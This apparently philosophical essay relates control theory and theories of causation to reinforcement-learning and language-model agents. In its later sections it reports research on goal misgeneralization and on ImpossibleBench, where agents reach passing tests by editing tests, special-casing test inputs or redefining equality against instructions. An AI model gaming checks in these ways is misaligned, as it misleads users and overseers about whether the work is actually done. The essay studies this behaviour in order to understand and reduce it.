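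Christian List and Peter Menzies go further. They call a cause realisation-insensitive if its effect would have been the same however the cause was physically embodied, and they argue that the higher-level state is then the cause and its particular physical embodiment is not. Butterfield illustrates their reasoning with a bull that charges because it sees a matador's red cape. The cape is crimson, but the bull would have charged at another shade of red, so the cape's exact shade is too specific to be the cause.

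One thermostat might store a setpoint of 20 degrees as 3 volts on a wire, and another might store it as 10100, the binary form of 20. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* notes that a setpoint can be a programmed value in a digital controller or a design parameter in an analogue one. If the rest of the loop is equivalent, both rooms settle at the same temperature. By List and Menzies's reasoning, the first room is at 19.5 degrees because the setpoint is 20, and "because the wire is at 3 volts" is too specific an explanation.

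However, applying 3 volts to the digital thermostat would not set it to 20, because each thermostat's comparator is built to read its own kind of signal. Replacing the stored value and the comparator together therefore doesn't change the effect, but replacing only one of them may change it greatly.

The setpoint also explains only some effects. On the day when the unheated room would be at 5 degrees, it explains why the room receives 14.5 degrees of warming, whether the heat comes from gas or electricity. It does not explain why a spark lit the gas at a particular moment, which depends on how the boiler works. So even if the setpoint is a real cause, it constrains the processes below it only where they affect the controlled variable.

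An advocate of the deflationary view can also accept this. Butterfield endorses Sober's argument that a higher-level law can follow from lower-level facts even if it has many different physical embodiments. The derivation would list each embodiment, and Sober sees no reason why an explanation should fail because it is "peppered with the word 'or'". "The setpoint is 20" would then be the shortest accurate description of the cause, without naming an additional one.

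Thalos (2009), in *Systems*, separates control from causation altogether. In her account, one thing ranks above another if its directives prevail when the two conflict. In her example, a driver whose brakes fail at the top of a hill has already lost control, although the car moves exactly as it would with working brakes until the driver needs them. Similarly, if someone disconnects a thermostat's dial on a hot afternoon when the heater is idle, the room's temperature doesn't change, but the thermostat no longer controls it. This explains how a goal could direct a process without being one of the events in it. But whether pressing the pedal would stop the car still depends on the physical state of the brakes.

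### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered another way to give goals a role without treating them as an extra force. He distinguished a triggering cause, which sets off a process at a particular time, from a structuring cause, which explains why the trigger has that effect in that system. When a room cools and its furnace comes on, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature. The structuring cause is the electrician's earlier work connecting the thermostat to the furnace rather than to the garage door.

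The owner who set the dial to 20 last October also helped to structure what the heating does today. That explains why a goal seems to govern the heating although it is not one of the day's events. The same explanation fits Barandiaran and Rama's tilted surface, because tilting the surface shapes everything the ball does later without moving the ball at each moment.

Dretske's distinction concerns the part a cause plays in a particular explanation. If the owner turns the dial from 18 to 20 at three o'clock and the heater comes on, turning the dial triggers the heating. For the rest of the evening, the same act is a structuring cause, because it explains why each draught brings on the heater at one temperature and not another. Structuring causes fit the deflationary view too, since an electrician's work is an ordinary event that changed some parts. But a simple version of that view, which considers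 only the latest event in the chain, needs correcting, because identical draughts can have different results in rooms with different settings.

### Three checks for any system

These arguments suggest three checks that an investigator can carry out before deciding which view is right.

1. *Change the target on its own.* Find something that moves the value at which the system settles without altering how strongly it responds to disturbances, and see whether the behaviour follows. In the equation for the heated room, changing *r* does this, because a disturbance of 1 degree still moves the temperature by 1/(1 + *G*).
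2. *Disturb the controlled variable.* See whether the system cancels most of the disturbance, and whether it stops doing so when it can no longer sense the variable. This is Powers's test.
3. *Change the embodiment.* Express the same target in a different physical form that the system can read, and see whether the effect stays the same.

| System | Target changes on its own | Cancels disturbances by sensing them | Same effect in another form |
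|---|---|---|---|
| Heater with a thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heater on a timer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Heater with only an outdoor thermometer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engine with a Watt governor | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | Yes |

The governor has no single target speed, but shortening its arms from 18 to 16 centimetres raises its speed under every load by about 6 per cent. Adding a tenth to the load still lowers the speed by about 5 per cent, so shorter arms do not change the governor's response to load. The marble comes surprisingly close to passing. Moving the bowl moves the marble's resting place, and a steel bowl works as well as a glass one of the same shape. The marble fails only because it has no sensing to block. The heater with an outdoor thermometer fails because it never senses the indoor temperature.

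Simple devices pass the first and third checks so easily that only the disturbance check separates them, but more complicated systems can fail the other two. In fever, the body's thresholds for shivering and sweating move together, as they would if a single target had changed, but in Romanovsky's animals with bacterial shock they moved separately, so no single target had changed. A caretaker would fail the embodiment check by keeping a room at 20 degrees Celsius when told to in those words, but letting the temperature drift when the note says 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. The caretaker's behaviour would then depend on the wording as well as the target.

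If a system passes all three tests, an investigator can use its target to predict and redirect it without knowing whether the target is stored as a voltage or a binary number. The prediction holds only over the range that the investigator has tested or has other reasons to trust.

Ellis could take these results as evidence of top-down causation, since changing the goal changes lower-level events and many physical states serve equally well. On the deflationary view, the results show that one part reliably influences the others. The investigator changed the target by changing a part. Some physical details do not matter, since many states serve equally well, but the remaining details could still cause all of the behaviour.

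García-Valdecasas and Deacon would object that the checks are too easy to pass, because a thermostat passes them all even though its target serves somebody else. Barandiaran and Rama could object that the first check is too hard. If a person's goal consists of the way many habits and circumstances fit together, an investigator may be unable to change the goal without changing other things too. That may be true of some goals, but if investigators can't vary a goal separately, it is much harder for them to show that it shapes the behaviour and doesn't just describe it.

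## Reinforcement-learning agents: where the target sits in training and in use

Engineers build a dial into a thermostat to adjust its setpoint, but the designers of a reinforcement-learning agent usually build no such part. They write a program that scores the agent's behaviour, and training adjusts a network until the scores are high. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether anything in the finished network acts as a setpoint. The answer also depends on whether they examine the agent during training or in use, because it is part of a different feedback loop in each case.

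### The training loop and the running loop

At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and its policy turns the observation into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, whose weights (adjustable numbers) determine which action follows which observation. During training the agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible, the discounted sum of rewards:

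*R*(0) + *γR*(1) + *γ*²*R*(2) + …

The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one common method, Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the discounted reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it calculates an error,

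*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and then moves the old estimate part of the way towards removing the error.

Suppose that turning left brings a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Turning right brings nothing at first, but leads to a second square where the next action brings 10. All estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each update removes half the error. If the system tries both routes once in every round, its estimates develop as follows:

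| Round | Turn left | Turn right | Act in second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Eventually | 3 | 9 | 10 |

Turning left looks better after one round, but by the third round credit for the 10 has reached the earlier action, and turning right looks better.

This is negative feedback, since each update reduces an error. The loop regulates the accuracy of a forecast, not the amount of reward. If the designer doubled every reward, the estimates would settle at 6, 18 and 20, and the errors would still vanish.

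Engineers often stop updating the policy once the system performs well enough. The policy still turns observations into actions, and those actions still affect later observations, so a closed loop remains. Reward no longer changes the policy and may not be computed at all, as when a delivery robot that was trained in a simulator with points for each parcel starts working on real streets.

Under Montévil and Mossio's definition, the scoring program constrains learning during training, because it stays the same while the weights change. In use, the weights stay the same while the actions change, so they constrain behaviour. This is not enough for the constraint view, which requires a goal that does the constraining, because the weights hold everything the agent has learned as well as any goal, including how to get round walls.

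### Why a reward to be maximised is not a setpoint

A thermostat set to 20 degrees responds both when the room is at 15 and when it is at 25. In reinforcement learning, no amount of reward counts as too much, so a policy that collects 200 points is better than one that collects 100.

Designers can build a setpoint into a reward, for example by making a heating agent's reward minus the distance between the room's temperature and 20 degrees. The reward is then highest, at zero, when the room is at exactly 20. Someone has to choose the setpoint, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) points out that the task's designer typically fixes the reward in advance. The paper also describes the reward hypothesis, the standard assumption that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some suitable reward.

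Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that animals' goals often do not fit this assumption, because a need such as food or warmth is a condition to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. One of their examples is gathering food while keeping risk within a limit. Suppose a day's foraging brings 10 units of food and a 4 per cent risk of death, staying at home brings neither, and the animal can tolerate an average risk of 2 per cent. It gets the most food within that limit by foraging on half the days. Now replace the limit with a penalty of *c* units of food per percentage point of risk. A day's foraging is then worth 10 − 4*c*, so the animal should forage every day if *c* is below 2.5 and never if it is above. At exactly 2.5 every plan is worth the same, so no value of *c* makes foraging on half the days the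 single best plan.

The example concerns a limit on average risk. If the agent can observe how close it is to a limit, a designer can often write that limit into the reward. For an agent with a fuel gauge, the designer can do this by ending the episode when the tank is empty.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put setpoints back by calculating the reward from them. An animal has several internal quantities *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as its water and glucose levels, and each has an ideal value, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on. The animal's drive *D* measures its distance from all the ideal values together:

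*D* = (|*r*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*r*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings about, or *D* before minus *D* after. The numbers *m* and *n* determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If *m* is 2, *n* is 4 and only water is away from its setpoint, drive is the square of the deviation. A drink that adds one unit of water then has these effects:

| Water level before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
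|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below the setpoint | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 below | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At the setpoint | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 above | 9 | 16 | −7 |

The same drink is worth more to a thirstier animal and has a negative value for one that has had enough. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) makes the same point about food. The drink is also worth less when the animal has another need. If the animal is 4 units short of both glucose and water, drinking lowers drive only from 22.6 to 18.4, so the drink is worth 4.3 instead of 7.

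Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviations from the setpoints. The proof takes a few lines. Let *D*₀, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. The discounted sum of rewards is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *γ*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + *γ*²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Each drive after *D*₀ appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of *γ*. Collecting the terms gives

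*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The agent cannot change *D*₀, so when *γ* is less than 1, it maximises its total discounted reward by minimising the discounted sum of drives. If *γ* equals 1, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. Suppose one animal's drive goes from 4 straight to 0, while another's goes from 4 up to 8 and then to 0. Without discounting, both earn 4. With *γ* at 0.9, the first earns 4 and the second earns −4 + 0.9 × 8, or 3.2.

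An agent trained in this way can act before any deviation occurs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use, animals were given a distinctive cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents that chose between doing nothing and starting a warming response learned the same pattern. The response is learned through feedback from earlier days, but it then works like the heater with only an outdoor thermometer, since it responds to a signal about a coming disturbance and goes wrong when the signal is false.

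These setpoints are used to calculate reward, so in an artificial agent they are part of the training program. If a designer trains such an agent, freezes its weights, and then changes the ideal water level in the program from 50 to 60, the agent will go on drinking as if the ideal were still 50. Its behaviour implies a setpoint, as the tap and pump did for the room, but the agent has no dial for changing it.

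### Three designs and where each keeps its target

While a policy is being trained on one fixed goal, the reward function specifies its target. In use, the target is implicit in how the weights make the agent respond to what it observes. Changing the target alone is hard, because no labelled part of the weights represents it. The policy may still correct well for disturbances, for example by finding a new route when someone moves the agent to another part of a maze. Changing the target's appearance is riskier, because a network trained to reach a red cross may not head for a blue one.

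A goal-conditioned policy receives a description of the target as an input. During training, its designers supply many targets and reward the agent for getting close to the current one. This input is the nearest equivalent to a setpoint dial, because an operator can change the target without changing the weights, at least among targets similar to those used in training. But the network need not subtract the present state from the target, as a comparator does, and may learn any rule that earns high reward.

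*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) sets two requirements for the description of the target. It must keep enough information to allow the best possible policy, and it must drop anything irrelevant to reaching the goal. For example, two photographs of the same spot in different light should have the same description.

An agent that keeps learning in use still receives rewards from the scoring program. If the operators change that program, the agent's behaviour changes to match after a period of relearning. The agent can also recover from changes that a frozen policy could not handle, such as a fault that swaps its left and right controls.

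| Design | Where the target is in use | Target changes on its own | Cancels disturbances by sensing | Same effect in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, frozen weights | Spread through the weights | Not by any built-in means | Familiar ones | Uncertain |
| Goal-conditioned, frozen weights | In an input | Yes, within the range of training | Familiar ones | If both forms get the same internal description |
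| Still learning | In the source of reward, and gradually in the weights | Yes, after relearning | Familiar ones, and others after relearning | Yes, after relearning, if the reward treats both forms alike |

These entries describe what each design makes possible, which may differ from what a particular network has learned. Most of the evidence on what networks learn concerns policies with a fixed goal and frozen weights.

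### The agents that ran past the coin

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this combination of intact skill and the wrong goal "goal misgeneralization".

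An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent in the study kept learning in the test levels without information about reward, and it turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

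Moving the coin is a version of Powers's test. If the agent had been controlling its distance from the coin, it would have changed course, but it did not. Langosco and colleagues then tested whether it was heading for the wall by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. It had therefore learned something closer to a direction than to a destination, and a direction does not specify a position at which the error is zero.

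The training method used two learned components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. The actor, trained in the same run with the same reward, learned to go right and also did not respond to the coin as intended.

The agents also learned to pursue means as if they were ends. In a game where keys open chests and only opened chests bring reward, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

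Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of a level went for coins anywhere in a level.

### Editing the maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

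In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, Mini and colleagues used three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, to predict which route the network would take. Their predictions were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze's layout affects which one it pursues.

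The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven of the channels had high values where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced their values with ones recorded in other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

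They then edited the map directly. Setting one of its 32,768 numbers to +5.5 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. But the control was partial. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the network's average probability of taking each step towards the chosen square was about 0.65 with one channel edited and 0.70 with all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

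This is the clearest evidence here that a trained network can contain something an investigator can use to redirect it. But the eleven channels resemble a sensor more than a setpoint. They record where the cheese is, so writing a false location into them is like diverting a torpedo with a decoy, which changes the torpedo's course but leaves it steering toward the loudest noise. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the pattern associated with cheese often has the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving cheese. If the pattern set the strength of a desire, adding more of it might be expected to make the network seek cheese more strongly, but it did not.

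The network's response to its target also varies. It sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. An advocate of the constraint view can say that a goal with a limited range is still a goal. On the deflationary view, the result shows that one group of numbers affects later ones, and that the size of the effect depends on the rest of the network.

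### Recent work on which goals agents learn

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains, with a proof, why ordinary training can permit the wrong goal. Suppose an agent is scored from 0 to 1 for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the same corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. A policy that always goes to that corner does as well as possible in those mazes, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may therefore produce this policy, which will do badly if the cheese is somewhere else in most of the mazes where it is used.

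The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Real training can also do better than the theorem guarantees, as Langosco and colleagues found when they got an improvement after 2 per cent of the training levels were random.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner. In effect, it automatically searches for disturbances that the agent fails to cancel. They prove that a policy close to the best when judged by its largest shortfall will also be close to the best in use, as long as the mazes in use were available for training and the reward was correct in them. In their experiments, current versions of the method reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

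In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and 96 more to reach one kind and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that never appeared in training.

Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the agents could have chosen erratically. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent should choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and the first over the third 88 per cent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted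 the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

The scores also reflected each agent's whole training history. A preference from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second goal did not involve it. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent valued the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Retraining is therefore a poor substitute for adjusting a setpoint, because it can add a new target without removing the old one, and how strongly the agent adopts the new target depends on what it has already learned.

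Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature becomes the target evidently depends on details of the network, the objects and the training, as well as on the reward.

Summarising 276 choices in 24 scores makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict, which is much of the practical value of attributing goals, but it does not show that the network stores the scores. A policy that people can read directly avoids this difficulty. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained in a small world where the goal was always in the top-right corner. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the actual task, and the agent got stuck when the researchers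 moved the goal. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a loss of skill than the skilled pursuit of something else. Retraining with randomly placed goals solved the problem.

### Whether a frozen policy is an agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.7 if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 0.3 if it chooses left.

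Suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the opposite side 75 per cent of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change will choose left to end up on the right. Kenton and colleagues use such changes to work out what an agent values for its own sake. If finding cheese no longer depended on where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

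A thermostat passes all three checks from the previous section but fails this test. If someone converts the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep it on as the room gets colder. Designers who knew about the conversion would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they count the reinforcement-learning training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different world, but they generally do not count the frozen policy as one. Powers's participants would pass, since they learned to cope when the link between stick and cursor reversed.

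The qualifier "in general" is needed because a frozen policy with a memory of recent steps could detect that its controls work backwards and compensate without changing its weights. The criterion requires adaptation, and changing weights is only one way to adapt.

Butlin reaches the opposite conclusion about frozen policies. He starts from Dretske's view that an action is an output that a system has learned to produce in response to some feature of its surroundings. Butlin thinks this is too broad because it would include the outputs of AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was given the right answer for each training image, and its answers didn't affect which image came next. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, has to discover which actions lead to situations where more reward is available. For Butlin, a system has minimal agency if it learned its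 responses through a process sensitive to whether they led to such situations. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that systems that use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may also act for reasons.

On Butlin's account, a frozen policy is still an agent because its history of reinforcement learning is still part of the explanation of its outputs. Butlin accepts that a second network, trained to copy those outputs from a list of correct answers, would not be an agent even if it behaved identically.

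If the two networks had exactly the same weights, they would respond in the same way to every disturbance and every edit, so Butlin's distinction makes no difference to what constrains the network's behaviour now. Butlin uses the history of training, which is a structuring cause in Dretske's sense, to set a standard for whether the network's actions succeed.

The CoinRun agent shows that what an agent reliably does can differ from what its training rewarded. Training kept whatever behaviour brought more reward, and the reward came from the coin. The agent fails by that standard when it runs past the coin, even though it succeeds at going right, which is what it reliably does. The thermostat with a bent thermometer had the same mismatch between standard and behaviour.

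A frozen policy still takes part in a running feedback loop, where it observes and corrects, even though the training loop that shaped it has stopped. Similarly, a thermostat dial set last October still affects the heating. A policy that replays a memorised sequence of moves has no working loop, so the case for calling it only a trace of training is strongest. Langosco and colleagues built a statistical test to distinguish these cases in a simple grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the wrong place was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and moved at random elsewhere.

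### Whose goals they are

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. The reward in reinforcement learning does fit this description, but the description is misleading about the agents' behaviour. The CoinRun agents ran through walls and the other agent hoarded keys, although nobody programmed them to do so. They pursued something other than the reward even though their designers had specified it correctly.

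That doesn't make the goals the agents' own in the sense that Jonas or Nahas had in mind. A goal that arises by accident in training is no longer the designer's, but that doesn't mean it matters to the agent. Hamidi and Deacon observe that engineers supply the rewards of artificial systems, while theories of homeostasis leave the origin of an animal's setpoints to evolution. If a goal had to originate with an agent to be its own, an animal's thirst would fail that test just as a game score does.

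Animals and trained agents differ more clearly in what happens when they fail. An animal that strays too far from its setpoints dies, while a maze network with frozen weights is unchanged if it never reaches the cheese. Homeostatic agents resemble animals more closely only if their internal levels affect whether they can keep operating, as a robot's battery charge does. Even then, an engineer may have chosen the charge at which the robot starts looking for a socket.

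## Language-model agents working toward a written goal

A language-model agent usually gets its goal as a typed sentence that anyone can read and replace, whereas researchers have to search a maze-running network for anything that acts as a setpoint. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, called a scaffold, stores the goal, carries out the actions the model writes, and calls the model again with the results.

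### From the goal text to the end of the task

Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, both have a command called /goal that keeps the agent working until a stated condition holds. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the loop in Claude Code:

1. The user types a condition, such as "all tests in this folder pass". The scaffold stores it and gives it to the model as an instruction.
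2. The model reads the conversation so far and writes its next action, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model ends its turn.
4. The scaffold sends the condition and the conversation to a second, smaller model, the evaluator. It returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason: not yet met, met, or impossible.
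5. If the verdict is "not yet met", the scaffold starts another turn, and the first model uses the reason as guidance. Otherwise the scaffold clears the goal and stops.

Codex stops when the working model itself judges that it has reached the stopping condition, according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*. It has no separate evaluator to make this judgment. If a turn ends while the goal is still active, the scaffold adds a prompt that repeats the goal. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code, reproduces this prompt, which tells the model not to "redefine success around a smaller or easier task".

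Both loops resemble the test-operate-test-exit (TOTE) unit, which George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed as the basic unit of behaviour in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. Someone hammering a nail tests whether its head sticks up, strikes it if it does, tests again, and stops when the head is flush. These units can nest. Each stroke, for example, consists of lifting and lowering the hammer, with a test for each. An agent's turn also contains smaller loops, because the model may edit a file and rerun a test several times before anything reaches the evaluator.

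Claude Code works first and tests afterwards, and it can also stop on a verdict of "impossible". A simple TOTE unit has no such exit, so a person following one literally would hammer a bent nail forever. Unlike a thermostat, both loops stop once they succeed, so they don't respond if the nail works loose a week later or a new change breaks a test.

### An agent with 12 failing tests

Suppose a company has a program that calculates delivery dates. Automated tests run parts of it and compare the answers with expected ones, and 12 tests fail. The company tells an agent to make all 12 pass.

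| Part of the loop | In this example | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | The number of tests reported as failing | The tests and the program together |
| Setpoint | No failures | The goal text, which the scaffold stores |
| Sensor | The test report | The scaffold, when the model asks it to run the tests |
| Comparator | A judgement of the report against the goal | The evaluator |
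| Output | Edits to files | The first model writes them and the scaffold applies them |
| Disturbance | A colleague's change, or an update to a software library | The surroundings |

The error is the number of failures, and a run might go like this:

| Turn | What happens | Failures at the end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent adds a missing line that seven tests depend on | 5 | Not yet met |
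| 2 | It corrects the handling of leap years | 2 | Not yet met |
| 3 | It fixes the last two failures, but a library update breaks three other tests in the set | 3 | Not yet met |
| 4 | It adapts the program to the new library | 0 | Met |

The size of the error doesn't determine how much the agent does, unlike in proportional control. A one-line change made seven tests pass, while the last three might have needed a hundred lines. The scaffold's code also doesn't specify how to repair a program. It passes text back and forth and acts on the verdict, which it could also do with a human programmer in place of the model.

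The agent also decides when the sensor takes a reading. Claude Code's evaluator can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate. If the agent ran the tests just before the library update in turn 3 and did not run them again, the conversation would show no failures, and the evaluator would probably end the run with three tests failing. A user who wants a stricter comparator can write a script that runs the tests after every turn and counts the failures.

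Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends countable criteria, such as the number of tests passed, because the working model then doesn't have to decide what is good enough. A count makes the comparison more reliable, but it may not measure what the user cares about.

### Reaching zero by changing the tests

Suppose one test expects a parcel sent on Friday to arrive on Tuesday, and the program's answer is Monday. The agent can correct the program or change the test's expected answer to Monday. Either edit brings the sensed error to zero. The second is like the nitroglycerin factory worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

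Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents cheat in such ways. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has problems from real projects with many files. They had a language model alter the tests so that no correct program could pass. The "one-off" version changed one expected answer, and the "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The main instructions were to follow the written specification and leave the tests alone, so every pass involved cheating.

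GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models also used less obvious methods. Some of their programs checked for a test's input and returned the expected answer. Others counted how many times the test had called them, so that the same input could produce two different answers. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

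The wording of the goal greatly affected how often agents cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts, all of which told the agent not to modify the tests. The strictest also told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent. Another OpenAI model, o3, still cheated 33 per cent of the time under the strictest prompt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change in wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

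One of the looser prompts included an instruction to write a program that met the specification but didn't mention passing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The target of zero failures must therefore have come partly from outside the goal text. The scaffold is one likely source, because it reported failed tests and allowed up to ten attempts. Training on similar tasks is another.

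Changes to the loop also helped. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, presumably because they could no longer use the tests as a sensor. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved performance on the ordinary tasks, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

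All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't measure how often current agents cheat. The tasks also had no honest way to pass, and an agent that can find a correct solution has less reason to cheat. But the results show that a loop can reach its setpoint while the agent disobeys the accompanying instructions. Anthropic suggests adding constraints to the condition, such as requiring that no other test file change. The evaluator can then check these too, if the conversation contains evidence about them.

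### Whether the goal holds over a long task

A thermostat's setting has the same effect after a thousand readings as after one, but a written goal might not, because the agent's input grows with every action and result. Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time "goal drift".

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as portfolio managers in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input) told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score compared each run with one without this pressure. For example, an agent that put 80 per cent of its available budget into suitable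 shares without pressure but 60 per cent with it would score 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 for emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case.

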